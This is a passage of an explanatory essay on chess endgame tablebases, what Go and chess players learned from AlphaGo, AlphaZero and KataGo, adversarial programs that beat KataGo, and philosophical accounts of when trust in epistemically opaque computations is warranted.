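4. Mark with a 2 every remaining position in which all legal moves lead to a 1.
5. Continue in the same way. A position gets an odd number if at least one move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and an even number if every move leads to a won one.
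6. When no more positions can get a number, call the rest draws.

For example, suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on g7, Black has a king on c8, and it is Black's turn. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) The black king can move only to b8 or d8. White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7, so both of those positions get a 1 and this one gets a 2. If White's king is on c5 instead and it is White's turn, moving the king to c6 forces mate, so that position gets a 3. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for fewer pieces first.

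Thompson's table for king and queen against king and rook had 1.9 million positions and took a mainframe half a day to compute. It gave a number of moves for more than 1.7 million of them. With best play, the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate, and only two positions take that long.

A separate program can check a finished table by confirming that each entry fits the entries one move away. This check is much stronger than testing a sample of games. If all the entries fit, a position marked 3 has a move to a position marked 2, and so on down to checkmate, while a player in a drawn position always has a move to another drawn position. The remaining risk is that the program that built the table and the program that checked it have the same mistake in the rules of chess.

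### What the tables overturned

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a fortress, or defensive set-up, with which a king and knight were supposed to hold out against a king and two bishops. Players long regarded the endgame as generally drawn. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops generally win, even against the fortress, although it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. The German grandmaster Karsten Müller writes in *Tablebase revolution in the endgame rook against bishop* that the verdict on a major endgame position very seldom changes, but that the complete solution of endgames with up to seven pieces has changed several verdicts.

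Some of these wins can end as draws in a tournament, because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 the international chess federation raised the limit to 75 for two bishops against a knight and five other endgames, but it went back to 50 in 1992. Many tables ignore the rule, so their values are correct for a slightly different game from the one people play, just as a valid formal proof can establish a slightly different statement from the one its author meant. Newer tables mark the wins that the rule would turn into draws.

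The longest wins came from larger tables. In 2012 Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov of Moscow State University finished computing almost all seven-piece positions on a supercomputer. In one of them, White needs 549 moves to force mate.

### Why players could not account for the moves

A strong player usually explains a move by pointing to something it achieves, such as winning a pawn or confining the enemy king. In the longest wins, moves often can't be explained this way. In 2006, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position in which the winning side needs 517 moves to reach the first decisive capture. Until then, the only steady sign of progress is a number in the table that falls with each move. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through some wins of more than 200 moves that had been found earlier, and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than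 a beginner.

A player may also be unable to see the difference between a good move and a bad one when choosing between them. In one position with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, White can force mate in 72 moves by moving the king to h7, but every other move only draws. If you ask why another move fails, you can look up a reply in the table that draws. If you ask why that reply draws, you get the values of more positions, and so on. Each answer is correct but concerns only one position, and none gives a feature that a player could look for in the next game.

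Players also have reasons for their moves that the table leaves out, because it records only what happens if neither side makes a mistake. Thompson told Friedel that his program made no attempt to win a drawn position and sometimes gave up its extra material because doing so did not change the result. A person with a queen against a rook would keep the queen and hope for a mistake.

### Attempts to learn from the tables

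In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, played with the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess computer, which used the table to defend with the rook. Browne started from a position he could have won in 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win within the 50-move limit and conceded a draw. He then studied the endgame and played again later that month from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move.

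In *Browne v Belle*, the blogger DavidMMIX observes that Browne's last 16 moves repeat one kind of zugzwang, a position in which a player would be safe if they did not have to move. The best-known example in this endgame is a position that the French master François-André Philidor published in 1777. White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7. If it is Black's turn, every rook move away from the king lets White win the rook with one or more checks, the last of which attacks king and rook together. If the rook moves to b2, for instance, the queen goes to e5 and attacks both. If it is White's turn, White can reach the same position with Black to move in three queen moves.

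The English grandmaster John Nunn later used tables to describe a full plan for this endgame. White first drives the black king towards an edge. White then breaks three successive defences, in which Black's rook stands on the fourth, third and second rows from that edge, and finally reaches Philidor's position. Some of the moves Nunn recommends are slower than the best ones in the table because people find a systematic method easier to follow. A winning plan therefore need not explain why the quickest move is quickest.

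Players can sometimes find such a method without a book. Friedel recalls that the future grandmaster Peter Leko, aged 14, failed to beat the computer with the queen. Leko worked out a strategy in his head that night and won flawlessly the next morning. But the endgame is hard even for grandmasters. Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko drew a winning position of this kind in 2006.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted machines to help people with harder cases. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) discusses making results intelligible to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy, quantity, cost and speed. Michie and his colleagues chose two bishops against a knight as a test and gave the endgame scholar John Roycroft access to Thompson's table. After Roycroft had studied the endgame at length, they tested his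 play. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he could not master all of it but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Roycroft also divided one long winning line into five phases and published descriptions of the winning method in *EG*, his endgame magazine.

They next tried queen against two bishops, where a table had again shown the accepted verdict to be wrong. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to describe its phases or any other important features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, which may be true, but some may have just been busy. The task was also needlessly hard, because a single line of best play does not show what goes wrong after a different move.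 Roycroft had been able to use a table to check this. The poor response is therefore weak evidence that the endgame has no plan.

The project's larger aim was a program that would find concepts in a table and teach them to people. The researchers started with an easy task, recognising illegal positions with a king and rook against a king. They gave a program called CIGOL two examples in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, on rows 4 and 5 in one and rows 5 and 6 in the other. CIGOL introduced a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labelled it "p39", and prompted the user for a better name. The user typed "adjacent". The program had begun to replace a list with a rule, but a person had to recognise what the rule meant, and the rule was much simpler than a plan for a 71-move win.

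### Whether a plan is only a memory aid

A tablebase can thus prove that a move is best without giving a plan, meaning a reason that covers many positions. Someone might reply that nothing is missing, because a plan is only a memory aid. People need "leave a multiple of four" because they cannot remember a long table, but a mind that could remember the best move in every seven-piece position would play them all perfectly and not need a plan.

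This is right as a claim about winning games. The chessboard has a fixed size, and a seven-piece table covers every position with that many pieces. But the rule for the counters does more than save memory. The table for 100 counters lists the 25 losing piles, from 4 to 100, as separate results. The rule identifies what these piles have in common and shows why it makes them lose, which someone who had memorized all 25 results might still not know.

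A defender of the reply can point out that chess tables have a short rule too, since the small program that does the retrograde analysis, together with the rules of chess, determines every entry. But a plan must also let a player judge a position from features they can recognise in it, whereas the program finds a position's value only by working through enormous numbers of others. The reply is correct to the extent that the features a player can recognise depend on their abilities. But whether the winning positions share a feature that makes them winning does not depend on anyone's memory. Counters have such a feature, and Nunn's plan comes close to one for queen against rook.

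Nobody knows of a plan for the 549-move win, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. The win's length does not rule out a plan, since a game with a billion counters can last 250 million rounds and still follow the rule of four. The same uncertainty applies to theorems that may lack short proofs.

Without a general rule, each additional piece requires an enormous new computation. This table gives the storage needed in Syzygy, a compact format designed by the programmer Ronald de Man.

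| Pieces | Positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | About 2 petabytes (estimated) |

Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables. In 2025 Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas produced a partial set for the chess website Lichess, covering positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column. These make up only about 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that they include about half of those that arise in real games. In 2020 de Man thought a complete set would become affordable within five to ten years. The longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky had found by 2021 takes 584 moves to reach a mate, a decisive capture or a promotion, fewer than the 1,000 or so that researchers had expected. A table for all 32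 pieces is infeasible, and Thompson told Friedel that just storing it would mean dismantling a planetary system.

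## Superhuman moves and what people learn from them

Because no table can cover a whole game of chess, programs that play full games have to estimate which moves are good. The same is true of Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any person. Strong players have studied the moves of such programs closely, and researchers have tried to measure how much the players learned.

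### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo combines neural networks with search. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaZero uses a single network for both tasks and learned only by playing against itself.

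The search examines one line of play at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves. At each turn it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average result the search has estimated for that move so far. The other is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours or that the search has neglected.
2. When the line reaches a position the search has not seen, the program estimates who will win from there. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end.
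3. The program adds this estimate to the averages for all the moves in the line.
4. After many such lines, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus is proportional to P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position and n is the number of times it has tried the move. If N is 10,000, the formula gives 0.01 both for a move with P = 0.5 that the search has tried 4,999 times (0.5 × 100 / 5,000) and for an untried move with P = 0.0001 (0.0001 × 100 / 1). With enough time, the search therefore tries even very unlikely moves, and it returns to them if their estimates are good.

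In training, AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves the search will favor and who will win. As these predictions improve, they give later searches a better starting point.

AlphaZero's search covers only a tiny share of the possible continuations and relies on an estimate at the end of each line, so unlike the computation behind a tablebase, it does not prove that the chosen move is best. Even a program that beats every human can be far from perfect. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, that version lost 89–11 a few months later to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games.

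A network's strong preference for a move does not prove that the move is best. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For one well-known opening position, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent in two runs and less than 8 per cent in the other two, where it strongly preferred a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

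### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played its most famous move, move 37. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where Go tradition strongly discouraged playing at that stage. Envisioning's *move 37* reports that commentators at first took it for a mistake. In a comment published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, said no experienced human would ever have played it. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

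AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also gives. The number is a prediction about people and does not measure how good the move is. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the search must have given the move a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call the move an exceptionally strong and novel idea. AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence for any one move, because both players made many others. A stronger program could give a better estimate of the move's value, but that estimate would not explain what the move achieves. Fan Hui credited AlphaGo's freedom from human tradition, which helps explain how a program could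 come to consider the move, but not why it was good.

### What Go players learned

Professional players began to choose better moves after AlphaGo's victory. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They judged the moves with KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human. For each move, they simulated 10,000 game patterns and compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game.

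The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also became more inventive. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. These new moves tended to come later as the number of recorded games grew, but they came much earlier after superhuman programs arrived.

New moves also became better. Before, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09 points. Players had apparently learned to depart from familiar moves with little loss of quality.

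They might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice. The quality of these moves rose too, although players could not have copied them from KataGo's best line.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality still improved between moves 21 and 50.
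- When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, players' replies were also better than before.

These results make it unlikely that players are only memorising moves, although copying probably plays a part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human players have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often since 2017. Good replies in new positions suggest some understanding, since players are applying what they learned. But the data contain only moves, and a player may have developed a better feel for promising positions without being able to say what makes them promising.

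Comparing play before and after 2016 also cannot show by itself that the programs caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from another study led by Shin, summarised in the review *Computers and chess masters*. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, perhaps because habits make the new ideas harder to absorb.

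### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Players can learn reasons from a program only if its calculations contain something people can understand. McGrath and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers used these numbers to train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict a concept such as how safe a king is or whether a player can capture the enemy queen. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

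They typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw position and on an untrained network but much better on the trained one, so training the network had made the information easier to extract. In many cases, accuracy began to rise after about 32,000 of the network's million training steps.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the study, compared games between successive versions of the program before seeing the other results. He thought AlphaZero had first learned the value of the pieces and then improved its understanding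 of king safety.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose a move. For example, probes could recover a measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from early layers, but not from the last shared layer. The measure also added almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. Most of the patterns the researchers found in later layers remained unexplained. They also studied the network without AlphaZero's search, which can change the network's first choice of move. Their probes could find only concepts that people had already named, so they could not reveal a new idea behind a superhuman move.

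### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people lacked. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. The researchers tried to find a small set of weights that scored positions in the preferred line higher than those in the inferior lines, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They treated each set as a possible concept behind the plan.

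They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, it improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Next, they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. This is a reasonable test of novelty, but it relies on how AlphaZero's own network represents human games, so it cannot prove that no person ever had the idea.

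Four leading grandmasters took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
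|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but would be lost without the pawn's advance. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it provoked. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept,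 but solved two of the four new ones.

That is more than players usually get from a tablebase, because they can look for a similar weakness in another game. But nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the method does not describe them. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what some of the examples have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise a pattern that neither they nor the researchers could describe.

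The experiment is also too small to show how well such teaching works. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have realised that the answers tended to be counterintuitive and started looking for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players. They could have tested it with a control group that studied random AlphaZero positions before trying the same new puzzles. They made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people.

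The scoring could also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another. They saw the idea but didn't trust it enough to play it. People also have sensible reasons to choose different moves from AlphaZero, which assumes perfect replies and has no need to save energy. A human in a drawn position may prefer a slightly worse move that makes the game harder for the opponent.

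### A winning record with a hidden weakness

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a Go rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. But the formula uses a single number for each player, and its predictions do not hold for some opponents.

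In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. The programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run its network to predict its moves. The first one exploited a mistake KataGo made in choosing when to pass, which ended the game too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and left KataGo about as strong as before.

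They trained another program against the repaired version and found a different weakness. The new program lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo did not search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough search to make it much stronger than the best humans. The new program still won 72 per cent of games against KataGo without the new passing rule when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

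The winning program was bad at Go in general. It could beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it lost to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo, so no set of ratings can describe all three results.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training probably included few games in which an opponent tried to create such rings. Its record was good evidence of how well it played in ordinary games, but not in positions that an opponent had searched for.

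Wang and colleagues report that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it well enough to beat several of these programs consistently without a computer's help. This is unusually clear evidence of people learning from a machine, since they could explain what they were doing and apply it to new opponents.

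Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge professional moves, so its weakness also affects how far we can trust their study. If the positions KataGo misjudges are rare in professional games, its mistakes should have little effect on an average over millions of moves. But a player who uses KataGo to study an unusual position could still learn one of its mistakes.

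## When trust in an opaque process is warranted

KataGo had an excellent record, but its users could not see its weakness. Anyone who relies on a program whose workings they cannot follow takes a similar risk. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque and disagree about how far tests and past successes can make up for not knowing its steps.

### What makes a process opaque

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definitions of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its elements that are relevant to whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

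Under both definitions, whether a process is opaque depends on the person examining it, and under the weaker one it can also change over time. The argument in Alpöge's files was opaque to every reader on the day he released it, but it may stop being opaque to Rubinstein and others as they work through it. The search behind Heule's five-colour proof will stay opaque to everyone, because nobody can go through two petabytes of steps.

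Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process essentially opaque if people cannot reach and check all its steps within the ordinary limits of human time, space and mental ability. They specify these limits because "could never" needs qualifying, as it is logically possible for someone to live for billions of years and read the whole proof.

Secrecy is a different problem. A bank's unpublished formula for scoring loan applicants is opaque to the applicants, but the bank's staff can read it, and if the bank published it, others could too. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on opacity that troubles even the experts who build and use a system.

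Size and speed alone don't produce that kind of opacity. A payroll program may have a million lines, yet an accountant who questions one payslip may need only the few lines that affect it. Humphreys describes simulations as too fast for people to follow, but Creel replies that the same is true of even the simplest calculation on a modern computer as it runs. People can still understand the calculation afterwards from the code and logs.

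### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Suppose a program reports the average of ten temperature readings. You may know that it takes an average without knowing that the code first rounds each reading to a whole number. You may know both and still not know that one sensor was broken on Tuesday and sent a zero.

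Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, lacked structural transparency without realising it. They ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and got different results, which exposed previously unknown coding errors. Faults in a particular run can be just as hard to see. For example, cosmic rays can change digits stored in balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal this.

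Neural networks mainly lack functional transparency. Engineers know the method a network uses to learn, and for a small network they could trace every number from input to output, but they would still not know what general procedure the network had learned or how much each part contributed to an answer.

### Opaque processes with checkable answers

An opaque process can produce an answer that anyone can check, as Cole's factors showed. If a program finds a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once, the school can confirm this without knowing how the program searched.

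A forecast can't be checked in advance, as Cole's factors could be by multiplying them. If a program predicts that a river will flood next Thursday, it can supply maps and probabilities, but the town can't confirm the prediction until Thursday, when it is too late to move the furniture upstairs. Before then, the case for believing the forecast has to come from what people know about the program and about rivers.

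People can often check only part of an answer. A school can check a timetable for clashes but may have no quick way to check that no other timetable has fewer gaps. People should therefore work out which part of an answer they can check directly before deciding how far to trust its source.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek offer an account of when people may believe results that they cannot check directly. They call it computational reliabilism, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

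1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones.
2. A computer simulation can be such a process.
3. People can have good reasons to think a simulation reliable without knowing all its steps.
4. People can therefore be justified in believing the results of a simulation that is opaque to them, and can give reasons for relying on it.

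The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to trust an opaque process. The first is verification, which confirms that a program solves its equations correctly, together with validation, which compares its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result. The third is the history of successes and failures with similar methods. The fourth is the knowledge of experts, who judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists have to rely on it where data are scarce.

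Their example of robustness compares two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions and assumed that people within each region mixed evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population infected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the regional model. The researchers traced this difference to the assumption of even mixing. The agreement on timing is good evidence that the timing of the peak does not depend on how the models represent contacts. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

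Ordinary reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable, not that anyone know it is. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a testing method must be able to give reasons for trusting it. This makes their theory more useful to people deciding whether to rely on a program, because they cannot simply look up whether it is reliable.

### How much a clean record shows

A history of success gives limited assurance when failures are rare but serious. If a program fails once in 1,000 uses on average, it has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3,000) of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. A clean record of 3,000 tests is therefore reasonable evidence against any failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but it does not rule out lower rates.

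In general, if the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone do not show that.

If people use the program ten million times, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures, which is compatible with a spotless record in testing. To bring the bound down to ten failures, the testers would need three million clean tests. Durán and Formanek's definition requires only that a reliable process produce true results most of the time, which is little help in deciding whether 10,000 failures are acceptable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the required reliability should rise with the moral stakes. Ten thousand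 missed tumours would matter far more than ten thousand bad film recommendations, so this seems right as advice about action, whether or not the stakes also affect what counts as knowledge.

Like testing, a proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input can lower the bound. Such a proof, like the one for the Lean checker con-leche, also covers cases that nobody has tested. But it requires an exact specification, and nobody has one for a correct flood forecast that a program could meet in advance.

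### Which past cases count

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble the uses, and it is often hard to say what counts as resemblance. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise this difficulty for reliabilism in general. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The process behind this belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception in favourable conditions, or as visual perception in favourable conditions at this exact place and time. These types of process may have different success rates, and a reliabilist needs to say which one matters.

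Suppose the flood program has been right on 3,000 test days, only 30 of which had heavy snowmelt. If today is a snowmelt day, the town has to decide whether to rely on all 3,000 tests, which give a bound of 1 failure in 1,000, or on just the 30, which give a bound of about 1 in 10. If the town narrows the description further, to snowmelt after a dry autumn with a blocked bridge, it may have no tests left.

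The town can reasonably narrow the set of cases when it has reason to think a feature affects the program's success. Snowmelt probably does, and the day of the week probably doesn't. But people need to know something about rivers and the program to judge this. A record can take the place of knowing every step, but people can't tell from the record alone which of its cases are relevant.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a program whose high accuracy was badly misleading. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". By Durán's account, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

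About 730 of the photographs, roughly two in five, showed people who were wanted or convicted. If the network classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, more than nine in ten of the people it flags in that collection are in the criminal group. But suppose the police use it, with the same accuracy, on 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals. It will correctly flag 95 of the criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 people. Only about 16 per cent of those it flags will be criminals, because criminals make up a much smaller share of this group than of the photographs.

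Durán goes further, objecting that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal based on facial traits alone, however accurate the network is on its photographs. He requires other indicators of reliability besides accuracy, such as compliance with scientific standards.

One could object that this brings back the demand for an explanation that computational reliabilism was meant to avoid. If a strong record is not enough without a theory of how faces relate to crime, then the record was never what justified the belief. Durán can answer that judging the record requires background knowledge, which is much less than an explanation of each output. This is a good answer, but it means that a record provides less support where people know little about the subject, which is often where they most want a machine's help.

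Conditions can also change after the tests. Durán and Formanek warn against moving a method that has worked in one field into a completely different one. An opponent can change the conditions on purpose, as the programs that beat KataGo did.

### Who vouches for the vouchers

Reasons for trusting a program usually depend on other processes, which may be unreliable too. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by placing people at random. If the random number generator is faulty, the results are not trustworthy. The researchers therefore need reasons to trust the generator, and then reasons to trust whatever tested it. Durán and Formanek ask where this chain ends and say they cannot answer.

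Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users cannot judge the tests themselves and therefore need certifiers, organisations that assess systems by recognised standards and that other experts can scrutinise. The certifiers need to know the main design choices and the problems the developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt take this point partly from Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, and it means that relying on a record still requires some transparency.

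They also insist that certifiers should assess the user along with the machine. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take this as certain, whereas someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can lead one person to a reliable belief and another to an unreliable one.

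Certifiers lengthen the chain of trust without ending it. The chain does not need to end in a source that nobody could doubt, because people can check it at various points against something they can observe without the program, such as whether the river flooded. It is weakest where no such check is possible or the check comes too late.

Adding a second checker helps only if it tends to miss different errors. Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 error in 1,000. Out of a million errors, the first misses 1,000. If the second misses errors independently, it catches 999 of these and only one gets past both. But suppose 500 of the million errors are undetectable by either checker. Each checker can still miss only 1 in 1,000 overall, yet at least 500 errors get past both.

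Testing the checkers separately would not reveal the difference, because their individual scores are the same in both cases. Somebody has to compare which errors they miss, or at least find out what they have in common. Programs with different authors can share faults, as lean4lean and the official Lean kernel did. Comparing CLASS and CAMB exposed coding errors in both, but they would still give the same wrong answer if the theory they share were wrong.

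### Experts, instruments and large collaborations

People trusted opaque processes long before computers. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that much of what happens in our own brains is inaccessible to us, even when we know the inputs and outputs. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness at a glance without being able to say how. If opacity ruled out justified belief, we could seldom be justified in relying on doctors or our own memories.

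This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject every opaque result, but it does not show that a program deserves the same trust as a doctor. Patients can ask a doctor what else the illness might be, and a doctor who is unsure can say so or refer them to someone else. Doctors also differ in training and experience, so a second opinion is partly independent, whereas a second copy of the same program will usually repeat the first one's mistakes.

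Instruments are a closer comparison. Durán notes that people trust a microscope because its makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, and because a community of trained users can accept or reject what someone sees through it. Few users know all the details. Duede argues, however, that relying on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, differs in subtle but fundamental ways from relying on an instrument such as a thermometer.

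If a thermometer reads correctly in melting ice and in boiling water, the physics of the liquid inside gives good reason to trust it at the temperatures in between. Nobody has a comparable theory for most neural networks. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes image-reading systems that identify one picture correctly and fail on another that looks identical to people. A correct answer from a neural network is therefore probably weaker evidence about similar cases than a correct thermometer reading is about nearby temperatures.

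In large scientific collaborations, too, no one person understands the whole. Humphreys accepts the parallel but says the sources of opacity are very different. When hundreds of physicists divide up an experiment, someone normally understands each part and can answer for it. A trained network may have no such person for the part that matters. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this kind of opacity challenges the accepted account of how scientists depend on one another, which relies on networks of trust between people.

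The contrast between a long collaboration and an opaque program is real but easy to exaggerate. Members of a collaboration retire and forget, and eventually nobody may understand some parts of the work. The developers of an opaque program can answer for how they trained and tested it, even if they cannot answer for a particular output. The comparison supports trusting programs when people can test them well, and it shows which safeguards people have to replace when nobody can explain an answer.

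### Whether the argument extends to language models

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, whose makers usually start from an explicit model of what they are simulating. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applied their theory to AI in medicine, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning in general. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies it to teams of people and AI systems. On this account, a reliable process gives people reasons to use its outputs, but new evidence can defeat those reasons.

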